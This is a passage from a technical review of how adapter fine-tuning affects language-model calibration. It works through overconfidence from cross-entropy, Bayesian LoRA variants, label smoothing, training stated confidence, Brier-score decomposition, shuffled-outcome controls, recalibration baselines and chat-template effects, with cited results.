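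Within a dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence on new questions with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a model's choice between "likely" and "possibly" revealed little about its confidence.

Liu and Cohan included "no hedge" when they ranked hedges from least to most confident, and much of the ranking's apparent stability across datasets came from that entry. Without it, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. In many models, then, the useful signal is mainly whether there is a hedge at all.

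Liu and Cohan didn't test models with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, so their results don't contradict its gains. The results do raise the question of whether hedges learned on short factual questions would keep their meaning on other tasks, since Eikema and colleagues tested only that kind of question. They also show that hedge counts are a poor measure of confidence. If an adapter removes every "probably", users lose a rough warning, but a developer still has to ask the model the same questions several times to find out whether it has become more confident.

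## Does adapter training make a model overconfident?

Fine-tuning rewards a model for being confident in the training answers, even after the model gets all of them right. Many models trained with adapters do become overconfident. But fine-tuning can also improve calibration that was poor to begin with, and there is little evidence that LoRA's low rank causes the overconfidence.

### Why training keeps raising confidence

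For a single token, fine-tuning minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −log p for the probability p that the model gives to the target token. The model computes each probability from its scores z as pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), so

loss = −z_target + log Σ exp(zⱼ)

To see how a training step changes the score zₖ, differentiate the loss with respect to it. The first term gives −1 if token k is the target and 0 otherwise, and the second gives pₖ:

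∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

Here yₖ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to this gradient. For the target token the gradient is p − 1, which is zero only when the probability p is exactly 1. That would require an infinite gap between the scores, so training keeps raising the target's score.

Take a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "yes", and a model that already gives "yes" a probability of 60%. Suppose each step changes the two scores by exactly the gradient. The first step adds 0.4 to the score of "yes" and subtracts 0.4 from the score of "no", and training continues like this:

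| Steps | Gap between scores | Confidence in "yes" | Loss | Gradient for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 77% | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 84% | 0.17 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 88% | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 3.06 | 96% | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 99.5% | 0.005 | −0.005 |

The model answers "yes" in every row, so its accuracy never changes. The loss falls only because the confidence rises.

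High confidence is justified on questions the model has learned, but training also raises confidence on questions it hasn't seen, because training changes the model's weights rather than individual scores. If the model is 99% confident on each new question and gets 70% of them right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.29.

### Why small datasets make it worse

Cross-entropy doesn't always lead to overconfidence. Suppose the training set contains many similar questions that the model can't tell apart, and the answer to 70% of them is "yes". The model has to give them all the same probability p, and the average gradient for "yes" is

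0.7 × (p − 1) + 0.3 × p = p − 0.7

This is zero at p = 0.7. The questions answered "no" pull the confidence down, and training settles at the calibrated value.

A small dataset may lack the "no" examples that would lower the model's confidence. Three questions of this kind will all have the answer "yes" 34% of the time, but 30 of them will do so only about once in 44,000 times. Developers also tend to make many passes over a small dataset, which lets the adapter memorise each question separately. By Tan and colleagues' measurements, an adapter with millions of weights can easily store a few hundred answers. Once the model recognises each question, the "no" examples no longer lower its confidence on the "yes" examples, and its confidence on both rises towards 100%.

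### Overconfidence in plain adapters

In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) trained rank-8 adapters for the base model LLaMA2-7B on six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. They computed confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

The worst case was WinoGrande-small, a set of two-option questions about what a sentence refers to. After 5,000 training steps, the adapter got 67.4% of new questions right, with an expected calibration error of 0.312. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was 98.6%. Its average loss on these questions was 3.15, while giving each option a 50% probability would result in a loss of 0.69. A loss that large means the model, when wrong, typically gave the right answer a probability of around 1 in 16,000.

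Dataset size seems to matter as the derivation predicts. WinoGrande-small has 640 training examples, so 5,000 steps of four examples each make about 31 passes over the data. WinoGrande-medium has 2,558 examples of the same task, so the same number of steps makes about eight passes, and the ECE on WinoGrande-medium was 0.230.

Confidence also carried over to other subjects better than accuracy did. An adapter trained on elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) had an ECE of 0.161 on new questions from the same set. On MMLU's health questions, its accuracy was 48% and its ECE rose to 0.342. On engineering questions, its accuracy was 41% and its ECE was 0.384.

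Yang and colleagues compare ways of training an adapter, but they don't compare the adapted models with the untuned LLaMA2-7B. Their results therefore show that the tuned models were overconfident, but not how much of that overconfidence came from training. However, they report that the loss on test questions became very large as training went on, which is hard to explain if the original model was equally overconfident.

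### Averaging over many adapters

Many settings of an adapter's weights fit a small training set about equally well but may disagree on a new question. Ordinary training keeps only one of these settings. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions of many settings. If three settings give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20, the average is 0.71, which is a better guide than the 0.99 that ordinary training might have produced.

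Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, builds this distribution after training:

1. Train the adapter as usual, and use its weights as the centre of a bell curve.
2. Measure how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from the centre. The curve is narrow in directions that the data pin down and wide in the others.
3. For a new question, calculate how much this spread in the weights would change the answer scores. Draw several sets of scores accordingly, convert each to probabilities, and average them.

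Describing the curve fully for 6 million adapter weights would take a table with 6 million rows and 6 million columns, so the method approximates it one layer at a time. This adds 1–5% to the memory needed for training and about 1% to the time if it is run once at the end.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns the distribution during training instead. It gives each of LoRA's thin matrices, A and B, a much smaller random matrix (9 by 9 in the main tests), which learned projections expand to full size. The training objective is the average fit over random draws, minus a penalty that grows as the distribution moves away from a broad starting one. Narrowing the distribution to a single setting therefore lowers the objective unless the data support it.

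The table gives the ECE of LLaMA2-7B with each method. It includes *temperature scaling*, a much simpler remedy that divides every score by one number, chosen on held-out questions:

| Training set | Plain LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| WinoGrande-medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.092 |
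| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

All three remedies helped on every task, and none changed accuracy by more than about four points. Bayesian-LoRA did best on the two WinoGrande sets, and Laplace-LoRA did best on three of the others.

Some of Bayesian-LoRA's improvement may come from label smoothing, which limits confidence by itself. Lin and colleagues trained with label smoothing, but they presumably took their ECE figures for plain LoRA from Yang and colleagues, who don't mention using it. The figures in the two papers match to the last digit on all six tasks. A plain adapter trained with label smoothing would be a fairer baseline.

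A model with a low ECE can also make some badly overconfident mistakes. On WinoGrande-small, Bayesian-LoRA's average loss was 0.79, still worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both options a 50% probability, which suggests that it remained very confident in a few wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues also tuned larger models on competition mathematics and computed an ECE over their chains of thought. With ordinary fine-tuning, the ECE was 0.122 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 0.090 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Bayesian-LoRA lowered these to 0.058 and 0.063, while temperature scaling lowered them only to 0.107 and 0.089.

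The main drawback is slower answers, because averaging takes extra computation each time. Lin and colleagues found that Bayesian-LoRA takes 1.2 times as long as plain LoRA to train and, with four draws, 2.8 times as long to answer. Laplace-LoRA takes 4.4 times as long to answer. A developer can avoid the delay by merging Bayesian-LoRA's average weights into the model, but then loses the averaging over draws.

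### Is low rank to blame?

The derivation applies to any cross-entropy training, whether it updates an adapter or the whole model. A low rank might help calibration by limiting what the adapter can memorise, or harm it by leaving too little capacity to represent uncertainty. Comparisons with full fine-tuning give mixed results.

Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, used both methods to train RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model that classifies text instead of writing it. These are the ECE figures for five of their six tasks, with the spread over random seeds:

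| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.120 ± 0.025 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.035 ± 0.017 | 0.046 ± 0.001 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 0.072 ± 0.002 | 0.036 ± 0.011 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.088 ± 0.012 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 0.104 ± 0.045 | 0.124 ± 0.007 |

Trojan and Gebala conclude that LoRA is about as well calibrated as full fine-tuning, with the better method depending on the task. The difference is clearly larger than the variation between seeds only on QNLI. In all their adapter experiments, longer training made calibration worse even while task scores were still improving, as the derivation predicts.

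They also limited the adapter further by having a second small network generate only LoRA's B matrices, while the A matrices kept their random starting values. Compared with generating both, this lowered the ECE from 0.040 to 0.028 on film reviews and from 0.119 to 0.100 on grammar. The task score fell slightly on film reviews, but on grammar it fell from 64.4 to 60.7. A simpler version of the generating network lost accuracy without becoming better calibrated, so restricting an adapter doesn't reliably improve calibration.

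*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found much better calibration with full fine-tuning than with LoRA when RoBERTa was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.018 for full fine-tuning and about 0.15 for LoRA. But the LoRA models were less confident, averaging 76–80% compared with 96% for full fine-tuning. Since ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, LoRA may have been underconfident here. The result comes from a single seed.

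Results from larger models don't clearly show that rank is the problem either. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) tested whether the probability a model gives to its own answer predicts whether the answer is right. After LoRA training, this probability was a weak predictor. Full fine-tuning didn't fix this, and left the ECE above 0.50 in all four combinations of model and dataset.

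The most direct comparison comes from Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, who study models that choose from a numbered list of options. They used both methods to train two Qwen models on the same 12,000 examples for the same number of steps. The ECE on a benchmark of 231 decisions was:

| Model | Untuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.278 | 0.165 | 0.141 |

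Both methods worsened the larger model's calibration and improved the smaller one's, so the starting model mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA with an added penalty for departing from the original model's outputs gave the larger model an ECE of 0.050, slightly better than before training. Each figure comes from one training run, with only 231 questions split into 15 groups to calculate ECE, so the small differences could be noise.

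### When fine-tuning improves calibration

The two models differ much more clearly across all of Li and Wagle's experiments. They fully fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight model on six mixtures of data, and its ECE rose every time, from 0.057 to between 0.067 and 0.134. The 0.6-billion-weight model's ECE fell on all five mixtures they tried, from 0.278 to between 0.088 and 0.204. The pattern was the same on 4,000 questions from six other benchmarks. The small model's accuracy on the 231 decisions stayed between 54% and 59%, so its calibration improved mainly because its confidence changed.

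The gradient that creates overconfidence can probably explain this too. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the gradient on that answer's score is +0.9, so training lowers the score sharply. The first training steps can therefore greatly improve the calibration of a model that starts out confidently wrong. A well-calibrated model has little room to improve, and further training mostly raises its confidence in answers it already gets right.

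A large but narrow dataset can still leave a model poorly calibrated. The worst result for the 4-billion-weight model came from a single pass over 95,461 examples, about half of which asked it to identify what a user wanted. Its average confidence in wrong answers on the benchmark rose from 0.60 to 0.73. Near-certainty was justified on one of the training tasks, where the loss on held-out examples fell to 0.001, but the model carried that certainty over to different kinds of questions. A mixture of 9,000 examples with more reasoning tasks raised the ECE only to 0.067.

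*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning had damaged the calibration of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and finds that supervised fine-tuning restored it. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so this doesn't show that calibration would improve on unfamiliar tasks.

Calibration also depends on when training stops. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured calibration after each of ten passes over the data, using a score for how well low confidence picks out wrong answers. The score fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by accuracy alone may therefore get a badly calibrated model even if the previous checkpoint was better calibrated.

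### Label smoothing and where it fails

*Label smoothing* changes the target so that complete certainty no longer minimizes the loss. With a smoothing rate β and K possible tokens, the target for the correct token becomes 1 − β + β/K, and every other token gets β/K. For the yes-or-no question above, with β = 0.1 and two possible answers, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The gradient for "yes" becomes p − 0.95, so training raises p when it is below 95% and lowers it when it is above.

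Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open models before and after instruction tuning and found that tuning made them visibly overconfident on MMLU. They then fine-tuned base models themselves, with and without smoothing. They describe updating all of the model's weights, so the results may differ for adapters. The ECE on MMLU was:

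| Training data and model | No smoothing | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Mistral-7B | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca, LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca, Gemma2-2B | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3, Mistral-7B | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3, LLaMA3-8B | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu 3, Gemma2-2B | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one point. However, smoothing does not identify which questions are hard, because it sets the same target for an easy question as for one the model will usually get wrong.

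Smoothing also helped much less in small models with large vocabularies. For LLaMA3, the benefit shrank from the 8-billion-weight model to the 3-billion one, and shrank again at 1 billion. Huang and colleagues trace this to the final layer, which converts a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A shorter hidden state limits how far one score can rise above the rest, and in a larger vocabulary the other tokens take up more of the probability. Such a model can't easily become overconfident, and smoothing can't correct underconfidence.

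Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this explanation easily. It is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to a built-in cap on its scores. But one would expect a cap to limit confidence, so the theory needs more testing.

Smoothing can also take a lot of memory, because the loss depends on the score of every token in the vocabulary. For 8,192 tokens of text and Gemma2-2B's vocabulary, a standard implementation needed 28 gigabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote a version that needs about 1.2 gigabytes and runs faster.

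### Training the stated confidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, directly train the confidence that a model states in its text. The model answers a question and then gives a number from 0 to 100. If it gives the number i a probability of qᵢ, the loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the Brier score, averaged over the numbers the model might state.

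Suppose the model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. If it always states a confidence c, its average loss is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c². That is 0.30 for a stated confidence of 100%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.21 for 70%, which is the minimum. A loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability is called a *proper scoring rule*.

ConfTuner differs from ordinary fine-tuning mainly in its targets rather than its loss formula, since cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target answer is always correct, and the model gets no examples of its own mistakes. In ConfTuner, y depends on whether the model's own answer was right, so mistakes directly lower the confidence it learns to state.

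The method needed only 2,000 training questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. The short run suggests that it trained an adapter, and the paper cites LoRA. These are the averages over five sets of questions, four of which the training didn't use:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
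| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

An overconfident model can reduce its ECE by stating lower confidence on every answer, but that wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC also rose on average, so the models' stated confidence did become better at separating them. One exception was Ministral on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Its ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.182 while its AUROC stayed at 0.51, close to guessing, so it had probably only learned to sound less sure.

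The models may not have gained knowledge of themselves, either. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to state a confidence for answers written by GPT-4o. Llama's confidence scores had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal states, so it must have relied on the questions and answers, for example by learning which kinds of question are hard. A model trained to judge its own answers could be doing the same, and its confidence might then become unreliable on questions whose difficulty is harder to recognise.

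## How can better calibration be told from a new way of stating confidence?

Suppose a model forecasts 100 yes-or-no events. It gives 50 of them a 95% chance, and 35 of those happen. It gives the other 50 a 5% chance, and 15 of those happen. After fine-tuning, the model sorts the events into the same two groups but gives them chances of 70% and 30%. Its Brier score improves from 0.27 to 0.21 because every forecast has moved towards 50%, although the model is no better at separating the events that happen from those that don't.

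The new forecasts are still more useful, because people who act on them will be overconfident less often. But the developer could have achieved the same gain without training, by replacing 95% with 70% and 5% with 30% in the model's output. To find out whether training did more than that, the developer needs a measure that separates how extreme the forecasts are from how well they distinguish events that happen from events that don't.

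### Splitting the Brier score

Put all forecasts with the same value p into one group. Let w be the group's share of all forecasts, q the share of its events that happened, and ȳ the share of all events that happened. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split in two steps. Within a group, the squared error is (p − 1)² for events that happened and p² for the rest, so the average is

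q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the cost of stating p when the real frequency is q. The second remains even if p is exactly right. Averaged over all groups, the second term equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the spread of the group frequencies around ȳ. This gives the *Murphy decomposition*:

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The three terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability measures the gap between forecasts and real frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much outcomes differ between the groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

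The table applies the formula to the toy example and adds a third invented model, which sorts the events better but is always certain:

| Model | Forecasts | Events that happened | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 95% and 5% | 70% and 30% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.2725 |
| Rescaled | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
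| Better informed | 100% and 0% | 80% and 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

For the untuned model, reliability is (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625 and resolution is (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.04, with the same values in both groups. The other two models have almost the same Brier score, but one only corrected its confidence, while the other learned something and is still overconfident. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used a related split into bias, information and noise on real models, and similarly found that training with different scoring rules could produce similar total gains from different sources.

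A Brier score can improve while resolution gets worse. Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026) tested Claude Opus on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its Brier score improved from 0.207 on events up to the end of 2024 to 0.193 on events from mid-2025 onwards. Resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, which means the forecasts were worse at separating later events that happened from those that didn't. The score still improved because the reliability term fell from 0.023 to 0.012 and the uncertainty term from 0.233 to 0.215. This compares two sets of questions, not a model before and after fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model's score could mislead in the same way.

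The uncertainty term in the Brier score is the same for two models that forecast the same events, but it depends on accuracy when the outcome is whether the model's own answer was right. If training lowers accuracy from 50% to 20%, uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the Brier score may fall with it. Any report of the Brier score should therefore include accuracy.

The decomposition has two other limits. *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes that it is exact only if every forecast equals its group's average, so grouping real forecasts introduces a small error. Resolution also ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a model has the highest possible resolution if it gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't. This model's AUROC would be 0, which would reveal that its forecasts are reversed.

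### What rescaling can and can't change

A uniform rescaling applies the same rising function to every forecast. For yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds:

| Forecast before | Odds before | Odds after | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
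| 20% | 0.25 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |

Every forecast moves towards 50%, but their order stays the same. AUROC depends only on the order, so it doesn't change. Resolution doesn't change either, as long as the same forecasts stay grouped together. If the groups have fixed limits, such as 70–80%, rescaling can move forecasts into different groups and change the resolution. Ranking the forecasts and dividing them into groups of equal size avoids this.

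An experiment with GPT-4.1-mini shows both kinds of change. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and trained the model to give its most common answer with a confidence. In one version, the target confidence was the share of samples that agreed. In the other, it was the model's accuracy at that level of agreement, which might be only 35% when eight of ten samples agreed. The second version's ECE was lower by 0.27 on average, with no significant change in AUROC, as expected from rescaling the targets.

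Both versions also made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling can't do. On MMLU-Pro, the untuned model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, and training raised it to 0.65 with the first kind of target and 0.68 with the second. Accuracy hardly changed, so easier answers can't explain the gain. Steyvers and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and don't say whether it trains adapters.

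Ranking can also improve while calibration gets worse. After training on three other datasets, the same model's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but its ECE also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18.

A higher AUROC means that the stated confidence carries more information, but that information may already have been in the model. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 before training, while a probe on its hidden states reached 0.837 on the same questions. A LoRA adapter raised the AUROC of the stated confidence to 0.774. The adapter may therefore have trained Gemma to express information that its hidden states already contained.

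### Training on shuffled outcomes

To check whether a gain depends on what the training data teach about outcomes, researchers can train a second adapter on data with the outcomes scrambled. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, did this with Phi-4 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, both with 14 billion weights. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on models stored in 4 bits, using preferences between pairs of forecasts instead of target answers:

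1. The model reads a Polymarket question with summaries of recent news, then writes its reasoning and a forecast. It tries again until it has two different forecasts, and the researchers drop the question if the forecasts never differ.
2. The researchers rank the forecast closer to the real outcome first. If the event didn't happen, 4% beats 8%.
3. Training makes the reasoning behind the better forecast more probable relative to the reasoning behind the worse one.

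The control adapters went through the same process, but with the ranking in step 2 randomised. They had the same kind of exposure to questions, news and reasoning but couldn't learn from the outcomes. These are the Brier scores on 2,300 later questions, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Untuned | Random ranking | Real ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 (0.214–0.229) | 0.214 (0.206–0.221) | 0.200 (0.191–0.209) |
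| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 (0.204–0.220) | 0.212 (0.204–0.220) | 0.197 (0.188–0.206) |

Phi-4 improved by 0.021 in total, and a third of that (0.007) also appeared in the control, which had no information about outcomes. That share is only a rough estimate, because the intervals for the untuned model and the control overlap and Turtel and colleagues don't report a test of the difference. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the control's gain could be between about −0.004 and 0.018, a range from no improvement to most of the total. DeepSeek's control didn't improve. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 learned more from the news articles because its original training data ended earlier.

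The advantage of the real ranking over the random one is better supported, since it was statistically significant for both models.

A paired comparison, which takes the difference between two models on each question before averaging, would probably have narrowed the uncertainty. In the prediction-market study by Li and colleagues, the intervals for two versions of Claude Opus overlapped heavily (0.173–0.193 and 0.181–0.203), but the paired difference was 0.009, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017, which excludes zero.

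Even a clear improvement over the control wouldn't rule out rescaling, because training on outcomes also affects how extreme a model's forecasts are. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, and the model's two forecasts are 80% and 90%. The 90% forecast is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so the real ranking places it first 70% of the time, although 80% is closer to the true frequency. Real rankings can therefore push forecasts towards the extremes, which random rankings don't tend to do.

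Phi-4's forecasts seem to have become more extreme. The share that landed within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 21% to 36%, but the share that missed by more than about 71 points also rose, from 7.3% to 8.9%. Turtel and colleagues don't report AUROC or a decomposition, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

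The shuffled control for Gemma's stated confidence avoids this problem because it used AUROC. An adapter trained with the confidence targets shuffled among questions reached an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.774 for the adapter trained on the real targets. Rescaling the stated confidence could not produce that difference. The adapter trained on real targets was still badly calibrated. It nearly always stated 5% or 95%, but was right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. It resembles the better-informed model in the table above.

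That control wasn't perfectly matched either. On MMLU, a program could read 470 of 498 answers from the adapter trained on real targets, but only 66 from the one trained on shuffled targets. Part of any difference between their MMLU scores could therefore come from answer format.

Random controls can also test one part of a method. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) introduces a form of LoRA training that discourages changes to the hidden state outside a few directions linked to ambiguity. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this training lowered Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) from 0.543 to 0.090. The same training with random directions lowered it to 0.136, and plain LoRA lowered it to 0.127. The ambiguity directions may have helped, but about nine-tenths of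 the improvement occurred without them.

### The recalibration baseline

A developer can test for rescaling without training another adapter. The *recalibration baseline* fits a simple correction to the untuned model's forecasts, using questions with known outcomes, and then compares the corrected forecasts with the tuned model's on new questions. One common correction is *Platt scaling*, which replaces each forecast p with

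p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(Ap + B))

and fits only the two numbers A and B. As long as A is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It fits a rising step function, which can merge neighbouring forecasts but never reverses their order.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared both corrections with models fine-tuned for forecasting and with their own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. The calibrator is a separate small model, Llama-3.2-1B with a LoRA adapter of rank 128 or 256. It takes a question and another model's forecast, and produces a probability distribution over the event's chance of happening. The distribution's mean is the new forecast, and its width shows the forecast's uncertainty.

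The calibrator learns from outcomes and from the spread of human forecasts. It needs the spread to learn how wide its distributions should be, because a single yes or no outcome fits a narrow distribution and a wide one equally well if both have a mean of 60%.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 1,614 questions from two forecasting platforms. OpenForecaster-8B is the same model after other researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to forecast.

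| Forecasts | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.633 |
| Untuned, Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.633 |
| Untuned, isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.638 |
| Untuned, Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.673 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.663 |
| OpenForecaster-8B, Platt scaling | 0.141 | 0.059 | 0.663 |
| OpenForecaster-8B, isotonic regression | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.665 |

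Reinforcement learning improved the Brier score by 0.028, but Platt scaling improved the untuned model's score by 0.034 with two fitted numbers. Reinforcement learning also raised AUROC from 0.633 to 0.663, which Platt scaling can't do, so it did teach the model something. The fairest comparison is between models corrected in the same way. The tuned model's advantage is then 0.010 with Platt scaling and 0.002 with isotonic regression, so most of the original 0.028 gain came from fixing a correctable error in confidence.

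A forecast that ignores the questions would score close to the best in the table. On this test, 83% of the events didn't happen, so giving every event a 17% chance would score about 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141, which matches the untuned model after isotonic regression. The average human forecast scored 0.061, so much better forecasts were possible.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator corrects Qwen's forecasts and also adds new information about the questions. In a separate test, a version that saw only the questions reached an AUROC of 0.650, better than Qwen's own forecasts, presumably because it had learned which kinds of event tend to happen. Part of the calibrator's gain over Platt scaling therefore comes from this added information, although Qwen's weights never changed.

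Simple corrections can fail on questions from a new source. Dai and colleagues applied the same corrections, without refitting them, to 3,208 questions from another platform, Kalshi. Platt scaling and isotonic regression raised Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.116 to about 0.15 and left its Brier score at 0.258. OpenForecaster-8B scored 0.244 and the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator 0.235, so both kinds of training did better than rescaling here. But fine-tuning didn't always transfer. A 32-billion-weight model trained for forecasting scored 0.258 on Kalshi, worse than its untuned version's 0.238. A developer should therefore run the recalibration baseline on unfamiliar questions as well as familiar ones.

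### How the chat template changes confidence

These comparisons are fair only if both models give their confidence under the same conditions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that the chat template alone can make a large difference. They gave chat models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The template marked the answer as the model's own in one version, while the other version put the same answer in the user's message.

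Models were more confident in answers marked as their own. The table gives the average increase on MMLU, in percentage points:

| How the model gave its confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

For the open-weight models, the researchers filled in each of the four options in turn, so three of every four answers were wrong. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for answers marked as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers from the user. The wording of the prompts also differed slightly, for example "your answer" and "the answer", so the template may not explain the whole gap.

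None of these models had adapters, but the effect could easily distort a test of an adapter. Suppose a developer pastes answers into the user's message for the untuned model to rate, but asks the tuned model to rate its own answers in a conversation. The tuned model could seem 16 to 27 points more confident even if training had changed nothing.

Using the template for only one of the models causes a similar problem. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE was 0.066 for the base model, 0.118 for the chat model without its template and 0.167 with it. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute the whole increase to training, although about half of it came from the template. Across all six models, the template accounted for a smaller share, about 0.03 of a total increase of 0.16.

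A better test has both models rate the same fixed set of answers in both positions. Suppose 65% of the answers are right and the average confidence is:

| Model | Answer marked as the model's own | Answer in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 88% | 70% |
| With adapter | 74% | 69% |

In ordinary conversation, the adapter brought confidence much closer to accuracy. But confidence fell by 14 points when the answer was in one position and by only 1 point when it was in the other. So the adapter mostly reduced the extra confidence that comes from the answer's position, and hardly changed how the model rates the answer itself. Comparing AUROC in each position would show whether the model also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

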